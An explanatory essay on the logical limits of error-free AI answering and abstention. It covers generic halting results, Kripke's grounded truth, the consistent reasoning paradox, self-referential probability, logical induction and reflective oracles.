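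The tester therefore succeeds mainly by recognising programs that crash by running off the edge of the tape. If the tape is endless in both directions, it has no edge and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open, *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) did too, and it was still open in 2015. Hamkins and Miasnikov did show that, for every version of the machine, about 13.5% of large programs are easy to decide because their tables contain no instruction to halt.

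Valmari calls results like this "an anomaly stealing the result" and invents a language, SpaciousC++, to show how easily they arise. If the first half of a SpaciousC++ program's text consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++; otherwise it halts immediately. The language can express everything C++ can, but almost all its programs halt for this trivial reason, so a tester that recognises them leaves almost no programs unanswered.

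For C++ itself, Valmari proves that the unanswered share does not tend to zero. The proof allows unlimited memory, excludes comments and counts pairs of a program and an input file by their combined size, n. Given a sound tester, we write a program whose input is a guess at how many halting pairs of size n the tester misses. The program adds this guess to the number of pairs that the tester classifies as halting, runs all pairs of size n in parallel until that many have halted, and then halts. The program and its input also form a pair of size n. If the guess were right, the program would have to wait for every halting pair to finish. It could not halt, because it would first have to wait for its own simulation to finish. But if it did not halt, enough other pairs would halt to make it halt too. So every guess is wrong, and the number of missed pairs must be too large to write in the input.

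If the program has p characters, the input has n − p. With 256 possible characters, the tester misses at least 256^(n−p) halting pairs out of fewer than 256^(n+1), a share of more than 1/256^(p+1). This minimum share is the same for all large sizes, but it is tiny. For a program of 1,000 characters, which must include the tester, it is less than one in 10^2410. The true share may be much larger, but the proof does not show that anyone would notice the loss.

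Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, distinguish the limits that come from forbidding errors from those that come from undecidability. They study languages into which programs from any other language can be translated automatically by adding at most a fixed number of characters. For any target failure rate, such as one in 1,000, some algorithm that is allowed to make mistakes meets the target at infinitely many program lengths. It uses an estimate of the share of programs that halt, runs all programs up to a given length until that share have halted, and declares that the rest run forever, although a few of them will halt later. An algorithm that must never be wrong cannot do this, and for long enough programs, the share it leaves unanswered stays above a minimum that is the same for all such algorithms.

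The proof relies on a question that a sound system must almost always leave unanswered. A string of n binary digits is compressible if some program of fewer than n/2 digits prints it. Fewer than one in 10^15 strings of 100 digits are compressible, because there are so few short programs. A system that always answers "not compressible" is therefore almost always right. But a sound system can give this answer for only finitely many strings, so it must abstain on almost all the rest. If it could give the answer for infinitely many, we could write a short program that runs the system on one string after another until it answers "not compressible" for a string of more than N digits, and then prints that string. Writing down N takes only about log N digits, so for large N this program has fewer than N/2 digits, which means the string is compressible and the system's answer was wrong.

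### Theories in which nothing is lost

In a decidable theory, a sound system need not abstain. Imamura's examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, and the theory of real closed fields, which covers elementary algebra and geometry. Tarski found a decision algorithm for the second. A program can decide which sentences of such a theory are provable and which are refutable, so the two sets are computably separable. Adding a word for the system's own verdict, as Sifnaios does, can make abstention necessary again.

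Time can still limit coverage. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which current models must hallucinate, because deciding a sentence of length n can take at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps, for some positive constant c. When cn is 10, that is about 10^308 steps. A model that runs out of time can abstain instead of giving a false answer, so here too only the loss of coverage is unavoidable.

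Practical termination checkers also leave some programs undecided. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests frontier language models on C programs from SV-COMP, a software verification competition. When a model predicts that a program will run forever, it must also supply a proof that a machine can check. If a system prints "?" whenever the check fails, the model's wrong guesses leave questions unanswered but do not make the system's "runs forever" verdicts unsound. The check works only after the model has proposed an answer. Recognising in advance which questions to decline is harder, and is the subject of the consistent reasoning paradox.

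## Can a system tell which questions to decline?

A system could try to recognise the questions it should decline by their wording, rejecting any that contain phrases such as "this sentence" or "is not true". Kripke argued that no filter of this kind can work, because ordinary remarks can become paradoxical through circumstances. Suppose that Jones makes only one remark about Watergate:

Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false.

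Nixon has made ten assertions about Watergate, five true and five false, and now adds an eleventh:

Everything Jones says about Watergate is true.

If Jones's remark is true, so is Nixon's eleventh assertion. Only five of the eleven are then false, which is not most of them, so Jones's remark is false. If Jones's remark is false, the eleventh assertion is false too. That makes six false assertions out of eleven, so Jones's remark is true.

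Neither Nixon nor Jones has referred to his own words, and neither needs to know what the other has said. If one more of Nixon's first ten assertions had been false, Jones's remark would have been true, so a filter would need the facts about Watergate to detect whether the remark is paradoxical. Kripke concludes that anyone who talks about truth, even an expert, risks paradox. Bertrand Russell is said to have asked G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and to have thought Moore's "no" was the only falsehood Moore ever told. But if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was paradoxical rather than false.

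### Recognising oneself under a description

Circumstances can also turn a harmless sentence into a diagonal sentence. Consider "The help-desk model does not answer 'true' to this sentence". Suppose that M runs the help desk but wrongly assumes that an older model, which abstains on everything, runs it. M infers that the older model will not answer "true", concludes that the sentence is true, and prints "true", which makes the sentence false. The reasoning would have been correct if the older model had run the help desk. M therefore needs accurate information about where it is deployed to recognize that it should decline.

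A sentence can also identify M by quoting its code. M could compare the quoted code with its own, but the sentence might quote a rewritten version that gives the same answers. No program can recognise all such versions. To see why, take any program P and let Q be a program that runs P and, if P stops, then behaves exactly as M does. Q gives the same answers as M if and only if P stops, so a program that recognised every rewritten version of M would solve the halting problem.

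To be safe, M could decline every sentence that mentions a model or a program. It would then decline many harmless sentences and still miss some dangerous ones. For example, "The next word from the office printer will be 'false'" mentions neither a model nor a program, but if M's answers go to that printer, the sentence is false whenever M calls it true and true whenever M calls it false.

### How hard is the ideal filter?

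We can remove the uncertainty about circumstances by using only the language of arithmetic with Kripke's truth predicate. An ideal filter for this language would detect whether any given sentence is grounded, meaning that it gets a truth value in Kripke's construction. Such a filter would also determine whether any given sentence P is true, because we could apply it to "P or L", where L is the liar. By Kleene's tables, "P or L" is true if P is true and has no truth value otherwise, so it is grounded exactly when P is true.

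In 1986 the logician John Burgess worked out how hard it is to decide which sentences are grounded truths. A program can list the sentences that a theory proves. Questions of the form "for every number there is a number such that …" are harder, and they may have many more alternations of "every" and "some". Grounded truth is harder than all of these. A sentence is a grounded truth if it is true in every fixed point. A fixed point is a pair of lists that may be infinite, so the definition ranges over all such pairs and not just over numbers. Logicians call questions of this form Π¹₁. Speranski (2017) reports that Burgess showed the least fixed point to be Π¹₁-complete for the strong Kleene scheme and for certain supervaluation schemes, which means that a program can translate every other Π¹₁ question into a question about grounded truth. Even a machine with a perfect halting tester could not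 answer all these questions, nor could a machine with a halting tester for machines of that kind, and so on through every finite level. According to Kremer, Burgess surveyed many ways of adding a truth predicate to arithmetic, and none of the resulting sets of truths was simpler than Π¹₁ or its mirror image.

The ideal filter would not protect M anyway, because the diagonal sentence D is grounded and would pass through it. M needs a filter that blocks the questions M itself cannot answer correctly.

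A filter can be usable even if it declines more questions than necessary. The consistent reasoning paradox concerns a system that tries to decline no more than necessary on a problem that looks easy.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from medicine. A patient needs a total dose of 1, in the shortest possible time, from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. Finding the durations x₁ and x₂ is a linear programme, which minimises x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the best choice is two seconds of treatment 2 and none of treatment 1. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good.

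The question is hard because of how it describes the rates. A sentence can describe a number, as Turing did, by a program that, given n, prints a fraction within 2^(−n) of it. Many programs describe the same number, so many sentences pose the same problem. Bastounis and colleagues call these sentences equivalent. A system reasons consistently if, whenever it is right about one sentence, it is right about all the equivalent ones. In their proof the faster rate is always 1/2, so with a dose of 1 the answer is two seconds of the faster treatment. An answer counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of a best solution.

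The paradox has five parts:

1. Take any family of sentences that contains exactly one sentence for each problem. Some program answers every sentence in the family correctly, and never gives a wrong answer to any other sentence, though it may run forever.
2. A program that always answers, and accepts all the equivalent sentences, is wrong about infinitely many of them.
3. No checker that always stops can tell in every case whether such a program's answer is correct, even when someone gives the checker a correct solution. A randomised checker cannot do better than even odds on every sentence.
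4. A program can be right about every sentence in some family although, for one of them, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute that its answer is correct.
5. A system with a time budget can answer only when it is certain and otherwise say "I don't know". Given enough time, it answers every sentence that has a single correct solution.

Part 1 holds because a program can compare the two rates at ever greater precision and stop when it is certain which is faster. It runs forever only if the rates are equal. A family with one sentence per problem contains only one sentence with equal rates, so we can store its answer in advance. If we allow all the equivalent sentences, infinitely many describe equal rates, and we can't store answers to them all. The program in part 1 is therefore tailored to a family that somebody has already reduced to one sentence per problem, which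 makes its success less paradoxical than it sounds.

Part 2 rests on a diagonal argument. Given a solver that always answers, we write a sentence whose two rate programs run the solver on that sentence. Both programs print 1/2 while the solver is working. Suppose it answers after t steps. If it chose treatment 2 alone, a₁ stays at 1/2 and a₂ drops to 1/2 − 1/4^t, so the right answer is treatment 1. If it gave any other answer, a₁ drops instead, so the right answer is treatment 2. The drop is too small to contradict the approximations already printed, so both programs still describe definite numbers, and the solver is wrong about them in either case.

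This sentence contains the solver's code, so it is at most 3,300 characters longer than the solver if everything is written in MATLAB. For N different failure sentences, the bound grows by only log N, so there are a trillion that are each at most 3,312 characters longer than the solver.

A simple example shows how the unprovable answers in part 4 can arise. Let a₁ be 1/2, and let the program for a₂ print 1/2 unless it finds a contradiction in the axioms of set theory, in which case it then prints a slightly smaller number. If the axioms are consistent, the rates are equal and "treatment 2 alone" is a correct answer. But proving it correct would require proving the axioms consistent, and Gödel showed that this can't be done from the axioms themselves. A cautious system could choose treatment 1, which is correct either way. Bastounis and colleagues state that their own sentences have no solution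 that any system could justify.

### The "I don't know" function

The system in part 5 reads both rates to within 2^(−n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each reading may be off by that much, so the system answers as soon as the two readings differ by more than twice 2^(−n). The table shows four cases in which the programs happen to print the exact rates.

| a₁ | a₂ | First certain at | Answer if it gives up after n = 10 | Answer if it gives up after n = 30 |
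|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | n = 3 | treatment 2 | treatment 2 |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | n = 8 | treatment 2 | treatment 2 |
| 0.499999 | 0.5 | n = 21 | I don't know | treatment 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | I don't know | I don't know |

This system's "I don't know" function is 1 for every sentence the system would answer given enough time, and 0 for every sentence it would never answer. We can approach the function by running the system for longer. A sentence's value may change from 0 to 1, as in the third row, but never back. We cannot compute the function outright, because we could then build a solver that gave an arbitrary division of the two seconds whenever the value was 0 and waited for the certain answer whenever it was 1. This solver would always answer and always be right, which part 2 rules out.

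So a system that must answer every sentence that has a single solution has to try for a while and then give up, and a user who receives "I don't know" cannot tell whether more time would help. More time never helps in the last row. That is the only problem on which the system could have guessed safely, since every division of the two seconds is correct, but it declines because it cannot recognize the case.

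The budget has to be adjustable to get this much coverage. A system that always stops after n = 10 is also never wrong, and its "I don't know" function is easy to compute by running it, but it never answers the third row.

In more recent talks, Hansen (2026) and Bastounis use the name "indeterminacy function". Despite the name, a value of 0 does not mean that a question is indeterminate, because the value concerns what the system can establish, and the dosing problem has a correct answer in every case.

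### What follows for general intelligence?

Bastounis and colleagues conclude, much more broadly, that an artificial general intelligence can avoid errors only if it computes an "I don't know" function. They argue that such a system must pass the Turing test by imitating a human in conversation, so it must answer equivalent questions consistently, as humans do. Bastounis adds that no modern chatbot has this "I don't know" mechanism and that superintelligence is impossible without it.

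Other writers are more cautious. *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, says it is unclear whether the results apply beyond mathematical problems. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, treats the theorem as a reason to reward abstention but does not apply it directly to language models, because they do not reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires. Ravikumar also distinguishes the "I don't know" function from abstention based on a confidence threshold. A model that abstains because its confidence is low is not computing the function, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is.

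The length of the failure sentences is another obstacle. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that the sentences can be fairly short because only a tiny part of a system's code handles this kind of arithmetic. But a neural network has no separate part for arithmetic that we could copy out. For a network with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, the sentence would have about 200 billion characters, and a person reading 1,500 characters a minute would need more than 250 years to read it.

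Bastounis and colleagues reply that a general intelligence cannot limit the length of its inputs, because humans do not. A person with a scrollbar can name the last digit of a string of zeros that ends in a 1, however long the string is. But this only requires scrolling to the end. To answer a failure sentence, the person would have to follow the code, and would presumably say "I don't know". A system that imitated people would say the same, so the Turing test gives it no reason to answer every question.

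The precision required is equally extreme. If the solver takes 1,000 steps, the two rates in its failure sentence differ by less than one part in 10^600, so the slower treatment takes no measurable extra time. Choosing it counts as an error only because the proof measures the distance between the two schedules, not the time lost. If we asked instead for a treatment that takes at most a tenth of a second longer than the best one, a program could always be right by reading both rates at n = 7 and choosing the one that looks faster.

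The paper also shows 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude solving one dosing question and failing on another. These failures are not examples of the theorem, because nobody built the questions from the chatbots' code. A chatbot can fail on such a question because it is bad at reading programs.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) reach a similar conclusion about general intelligence in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, without using exact numbers or equivalent sentences. Their system judges whether programs are well-behaved, meaning they stop on every input, and it may abstain. Like the program that contradicted the halting tester H, their program loops forever only if the system calls it well-behaved. An error-free system therefore cannot give that answer, although it is correct. Anyone who trusts the system, meaning they assume it makes no false claims, can follow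 this proof and give the answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan define a human-level system as one that has some chance of solving each instance that a human can provably solve. By this definition, they conclude, no accurate and trusted system is human-level. The proof is correct, but a person would also fail to meet the definition. We could build a similar program around one person's answers, and other people who trusted that person could solve it while the person could not. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans are superior to machines in general. Their result also depends on the trust being justified, because if the system makes mistakes, the human's proof starts from a false assumption.

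### Does a second model help?

A checker, C, can catch errors that M cannot avoid, just as the program N could classify D correctly by running M first. But we can then write a sentence about both M and C:

V: Either M answers "true" to this sentence and C rejects that answer, or M answers "false" and C approves it.

| M's answer | C's verdict | V is | M is | C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | approves | false | wrong | wrong |
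| true | rejects | true | right | wrong |
| false | approves | true | wrong | wrong |
| false | rejects | false | right | wrong |

C is wrong in every row, including the two in which M is right. C can avoid the error by declining to give a verdict, but then it has to recognise that V is a question to decline, which is what we wanted it to do for M. If we add a third model to judge C's verdicts, the same problem arises with a sentence about all three. We can treat a chain of any length as one program with one final verdict, and that program has its own diagonal sentence.

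Bastounis and colleagues prove part 3 in the same way. They write a dosing question whose rate programs run both the solver and the checker on the question itself. If the checker approves the solver's answer, one of the rates drops and makes the answer wrong. If the checker rejects the answer, both rates stay at exactly 1/2, so any division of the two seconds is correct. This question is at most 4,400 characters longer than the solver and checker combined.

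Giving the checker a correct solution does not help, because a problem can have more than one. Suppose the checker knows that "treatment 1 alone" is a correct answer, and the solver has answered "treatment 2 alone". The solver is right if the rates are exactly equal and wrong otherwise, and no program can always tell whether they are equal.

Letting the checker toss coins does not help either. Suppose that a randomised checker gave the correct verdict with a probability above 1/2 on every sentence. An ordinary program could then try all possible sequences of coin tosses, from shortest to longest, add up the probability of each verdict, and return the first verdict whose total exceeds 1/2. Only the correct verdict can reach that total, so the program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Converting the randomised checker into this program adds at most 1,800 characters in MATLAB.

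Bastounis and colleagues claim more than they prove when they conclude that a system is either completely certain or no better than a coin toss, and cannot be "almost sure". The conversion gives a perfect checker only for the sentences on which the randomised checker is right more than half the time, and we may not know which sentences those are. The limit also concerns the sentence the checker handles worst, with the probability taken over the checker's random choices, so a checker could still be right about 99.9% of the questions people ask.

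## Do probabilities do better than a third answer?

Instead of giving a verdict, a model can report how uncertain it is by giving each sentence a probability. A probability of 0.7 leaves open both that the sentence is true and that it is false. Like an abstention, it can't be false about a single sentence, and it tells the user more than a blank does. The trouble starts when a sentence is about the probability it receives. Write P(X) for an agent's probability for a sentence X, and consider the probabilistic liar:

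Z: P(Z) is less than 0.5.

If the agent gives Z a probability of 0.3, Z is true because 0.3 is less than 0.5, and an agent that notices this should move to 1. That makes Z false, so the agent should move to 0, which makes Z true again. Settling on exactly 0.5 does not help, because 0.5 is not less than 0.5, so Z is false.

Many probabilities that affect their own subject matter cause no such trouble. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, discusses two cases that draw on work by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. James has to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Alice's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so if Alice gives her promotion a probability of x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. A probability is stable if it equals the chance that results from it.

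| Case | Chance that results from probability x | Stable probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| James's jump | x | all |
| Alice's promotion | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Z | 1 if x is less than 0.5, otherwise 0 | none |

James's case resembles the truth-teller, since any value is stable. Alice's case and Z both reverse the agent's opinion, but Alice's chance changes gradually while Z's jumps. If we plot the resulting chance against x, a stable probability is a point where the graph meets the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A continuous curve must meet this line, because it starts on or above it and ends on or below it. Continuity therefore guarantees a fixed point here, as monotonicity does in Kripke's construction. Z has no stable probability because its graph jumps over the line at 0.5.

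### An agent that knows its own probabilities

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Caie used a sentence like Z to show that two attractive requirements on a rational agent conflict. Probabilism requires the agent's probabilities to obey the usual laws, so that P(X) and P(not X) add up to 1. Introspection requires the agent to know what its probabilities are.

1. Suppose that P(Z) is at least 0.5. The agent knows this, so it is certain that Z is false, and P(Z) is 0. This contradicts the supposition.
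2. Suppose that P(Z) is less than 0.5. The agent knows this, so it is certain that Z is true, and P(Z) is 1. This is also a contradiction.

According to Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Caie's version of the argument requires the agent to be only more than 50% confident, rather than certain, about whether its probability for Z is below 0.5. In the first case, P(not Z) is then above 0.5, so P(Z) is below 0.5, which contradicts the assumption of that case. The second case fails in the same way. But the agent must be able to distinguish 0.5 from every value below it, however close.

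Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, prove a similar result for a formal theory in which everything provable has probability 1. Adding the axiom "if P(X) = 1, then P(P(X) = 1) = 1" makes the theory inconsistent, but adding its converse does not. They note that this does not rule out an agent that satisfies the principle without the theory proving it.

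Caie questions probabilism instead. One standard argument for it is that probabilities are more accurate when they obey the laws. Suppose we measure an agent's error by the squared distance between each probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), added up for Z and "not Z". An agent that obeys the laws does best by giving 0.5 to both. Z is then false, and the total error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that breaks them by giving 0.5 to Z and 1 to "not Z" has an error of 0.25, which is the lowest possible.

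So breaking the laws of probability improves accuracy here. But the second agent is certain that Z is false and still gives Z a probability of 1/2, so what a user learns depends on whether they ask about Z or "not Z".

### Knowing a probability to within a margin

The other way out is to weaken introspection. Suppose an agent can detect its own probability only to within a margin of ε, with every value in that range equally likely. For a version of Z with a threshold of 0.8, as far as the agent can tell, the chance that the sentence is true falls gradually from 1 to 0 as its probability rises from 0.8 − ε to 0.8 + ε, instead of jumping. The chance equals the agent's probability at (0.8 + ε)/(1 + 2ε).

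| Margin ε | Stable probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.794 |
| 0.001 | 0.7994 |
| 0 | none |

As the margin shrinks, the stable probability approaches the threshold, but with no margin at all it disappears.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a principle that keeps the margin smaller than any positive number without letting it reach zero. They developed it around a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with AI safety. They were looking for a way around Tarski's theorem and found truth-value gaps unsatisfying. In an extract from their paper, MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object that a language with gaps has no predicate for being undefined and no limit on how many sentences are undefined. They propose that a language which cannot contain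 its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function. Their reflection principle states that, for every sentence X and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(X) < b, then P(a < P(X) < b) = 1.

The condition is about the agent's actual probability for X. The second pair of brackets contains a sentence that the agent itself considers. So the agent is certain of every true statement that places its probability for X strictly between two fractions.

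*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the result, applies the principle to the sentence W: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%".

- If P(W) were 0.2, the agent would be certain that P(W) was between 0.1 and 0.25. It would therefore be certain of W, and P(W) would be 1. The same goes for any other value below 0.3, because there is always a fraction between that value and 0.3.
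- If P(W) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that P(W) was above 0.35. It would be certain that W was false, and P(W) would be 0. The same goes for any other value above 0.3.
- If P(W) is exactly 0.3, every open interval around it contains values on both sides of 0.3. The agent is certain that P(W) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain which side of 0.3 it is on.

The only possible value is therefore 0.3. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that its probability is slightly below 0.3.

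This shows what P(W) must be if the principle holds, but we also need an assignment that satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. For each assignment P, consider the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true interval statement about P. We want a P that belongs to its own set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's theorem for functions whose values are sets, guarantees that one exists if the sets meet a continuity condition: whenever a sequence of assignments approaches P, and members of their sets approach some assignment Q, Q must be in the set for P.

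The proof works with open intervals because, if P(X) is strictly between a and b, the assignments that approach P eventually give X values between a and b too. The proof would fail for exact statements such as P(X) = 0.3, because probabilities can approach 0.3 without ever equalling it.

### The price of inexact self-knowledge

An agent of this kind can be certain that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but it cannot in general be certain whether it is exactly 70%. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers this a modest limitation because programmers already avoid testing whether two decimal numbers are exactly equal.

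The problem is more serious at the ends of the scale. Consider the sentence "My probability for this sentence is less than 1". If the agent's probability were below 1, the agent could place it below some fraction less than 1, so it would be certain of the sentence, a contradiction. The probability is therefore 1, which means the agent is certain of a false sentence. It thinks that its probability is less than 1 by an amount smaller than any fraction it can name.

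This agent is certain that its probability is below 1 − 1/n for some whole number n, yet it gives probability 0 to this being true of each particular n. Campbell-Moore (2015) objects to this feature of the construction in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. It violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability that some number has a property to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

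The agent also cannot be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle and the laws of probability. If it were certain, it could follow the argument above, conclude that its probability was exactly 1 and reject the sentence.

Schechter describes a paradox at the other end of the probability scale. Let N be the sentence "The rational probability of N is 0". It seems irrational to give positive probability to any claim of the form "X, and the rational probability of X is 0". When X is N, both parts of the claim are equivalent to N, so the rational probability of N is 0. But that is what N states, so we have proved N, and a proven sentence should not have probability 0.

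Schechter points out that the argument uses neither excluded middle nor the rule that a supposition is false if it leads to a contradiction, so the most common restrictions on logic do not block it. A gap theorist would have to say that N has no rational probability. The 2013 assignment gives the corresponding sentence, "My probability for this sentence is 0", a probability of 0, even though this makes the sentence true. The assignment avoids the paradox because the agent cannot be certain of everything the proof uses.

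Probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 are therefore safe in a way that 0 and 1 are not. The existence proof gives no method for computing the probabilities, which is another drawback for anyone who wants to build a model.

### Prices that converge on the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that computes probabilities for sentences about itself. It revises these probabilities every day as a slow process supplies it with proven theorems. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A series of prices is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

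"Logical Induction" gives a logical inductor a new sentence each day: "The price of this sentence today is less than 80 cents". Its paradox resistance theorem states that each day's price for that day's sentence converges to 80 cents. The same holds if the threshold is any other fraction of a dollar strictly between 0 and 1.

If the price were predictably 70 cents, every share would pay $1, so traders would buy. If it were predictably 90 cents, the shares would pay nothing, so traders would sell. The price has to get so close to 80 cents that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on, and it must look 80% likely to fall below. A trader who buys at about 80 cents then gains 20 cents four times out of five and loses 80 cents the fifth time, breaking even on average.

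This works because the traders have to be continuous. A trader may not buy one share at every price below 80 cents and sell one at every price from 80 cents up, because the amount it trades would then jump at 80 cents. That amount may change steeply with the price but must not jump, so every trader that goes from buying to selling passes through a price at which it does neither. The algorithm combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader cannot profit. It considers the function

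new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy,

with a sale counting as a negative purchase and the result kept between 0 and 1. The function is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some set of prices stays the same. At those prices, the trader buys nothing except shares that already cost $1 and sells nothing except shares that already cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to such prices by searching.

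A logical inductor's estimates of its own probabilities also have a margin of error. It learns to determine whether its probability is between two limits, except when the probability is very close to one of them. This margin may shrink towards zero over time.

Each day's sentence still has an ordinary truth value, like D. Once the algorithm has set the price, anyone can compute it precisely enough to see whether it is below 80 cents. The price is a good forecast by the standards of efficient traders, but it doesn't give the sentence a third status. The guarantee also concerns the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, with poor bounds on how fast it converges, so we can learn little from the theorem about the price on any particular day.

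### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, remove the jump with randomness. Their oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult, answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program R returns 1 greater than p?", where R may toss coins and consult the same oracle. For programs that always stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

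The liar program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is above 0.5, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always return 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would answer 0 and the program would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle has to give each answer half the time.

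The oracle's odds depend on the probability the program asks about. If the program asks about 0.8 instead, the program must return 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle has the right odds for all programs at once.

Whether the oracle makes a mistake about the liar program depends on what its answers mean. If 1 means "the probability is at least p" and 0 means "the probability is at most p", randomness makes a correct answer possible, because both answers are correct when the probability is exactly p. If the answer is a prediction of what the program will return this time, it is wrong every time, even with randomness, because the program always returns the opposite of the oracle's answer.

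Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracles for game theory. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other's choice and respond in their own interest. If they consult a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents using such an oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some oracle.

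The oracle also answers questions about programs that may never stop. It treats such a program as if it always returned 0 or 1, and assigns any probability of never stopping to these outputs in some consistent way. Its answer about a program that runs forever can therefore be arbitrary, with nothing to show that it is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that we cannot use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem, because they can randomise their answers, which removes too much information. It also shows that a program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, though no program can compute one exactly.

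Two recent papers apply the oracles to agents that learn about one another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all the players in a game access to the same oracle, so that they can reason about each other's strategies without simulating one another endlessly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of learning among several agents, and gives the liar program as an example that forces the oracle to answer at random.

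Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an ideal predictor of binary sequences. Solomonoff's original predictor combines all the hypotheses in a large class, but computing its forecasts requires more computational power than the hypotheses have. Giving the hypotheses an ordinary oracle doesn't close this gap, because computing the forecasts then requires a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the ideal predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it combines, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts.

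Kusum uses this to compare the predictor with rules that make no prediction about some digits. One such rule is that every even-numbered digit repeats the digit before it, which leaves the odd-numbered digits open. Kusum turns the rule into a complete hypothesis by using the predictor's forecasts for the odd-numbered digits, so the hypothesis differs from the predictor only where the rule applies. Its total advantage over the predictor, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities given to the actual digits, is at most (k + C) ln 2, where k is the length in bits of the shortest description of the hypothesis in terms of the predictor's forecasts and C is a constant. The predictor therefore does almost as well as the rule on the digits the rule covers, even if the other digits follow no computable pattern.

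### Ranges, indeterminate beliefs and sets

Philosophers have looked for a third option within probability. Campbell-Moore argues that sentences like Z, which one might prefer to ban, can arise by accident, as in Kripke's Watergate example. Suppose that Smith, a candidate for Prime Minister, remarks that he does not give a high probability to anything the winner of the election says today. If Smith wins, the remark is about itself.

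Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's construction so that some sentences have only a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1. Introspection takes the form "if the statement 'P(X) is at least a' is true, the agent is certain of it", where "true" is Kripke's predicate. For Z, neither "P(Z) is at least 0.5" nor "P(Z) is less than 0.5" counts as true, so neither half of Caie's argument can begin.

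Campbell-Moore's final theory adopts Kripke's method and has the same difficulty. The theory uses classical logic and does not include the sentence "P(Z) is less than 0.5", so it must include its negation, which is "not Z". Yet it does not count "not Z" as true, just as Kripke's theory with two-valued logic restored includes L without counting it as true.

Caie (2012), in *Belief and Indeterminacy*, argues instead that it should be indeterminate whether an agent believes Buridan's sentence "You do not believe this sentence". This indeterminate state is an attitude of its own, neither belief nor the absence of belief, so the paradox cannot start from the assumption that the agent either believes the sentence or doesn't.

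Bowen proposes suspending judgement about Z. We can represent this attitude by a set of probabilities, such as all those from 0.2 to 0.8. Z is more likely than a fair coin landing heads on some of these probabilities and less likely on others, so the agent has no opinion about which is more likely. Bowen insists that this attitude is determinate. The agent definitely has no such opinion, and the set as a whole describes its state of mind. A set with members on both sides of 0.5 gives no single value that would make the agent certain of Z or of its negation.

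But a new sentence can mention the set. Bowen's fourth chapter takes up this revenge problem, which we can illustrate with the following sentence:

Z₁: Every probability in the agent's set for Z₁ is less than 0.5.

Suspending judgement is no more stable than choosing a number. Suppose the agent suspends judgement on Z₁ by holding a set of probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. The set contains 0.8, so Z₁ is false, and an agent that knows its own set should be certain of this. Its set would then contain only 0, which would make Z₁ true. Moving to a set that contains only 1 would make Z₁ false again.

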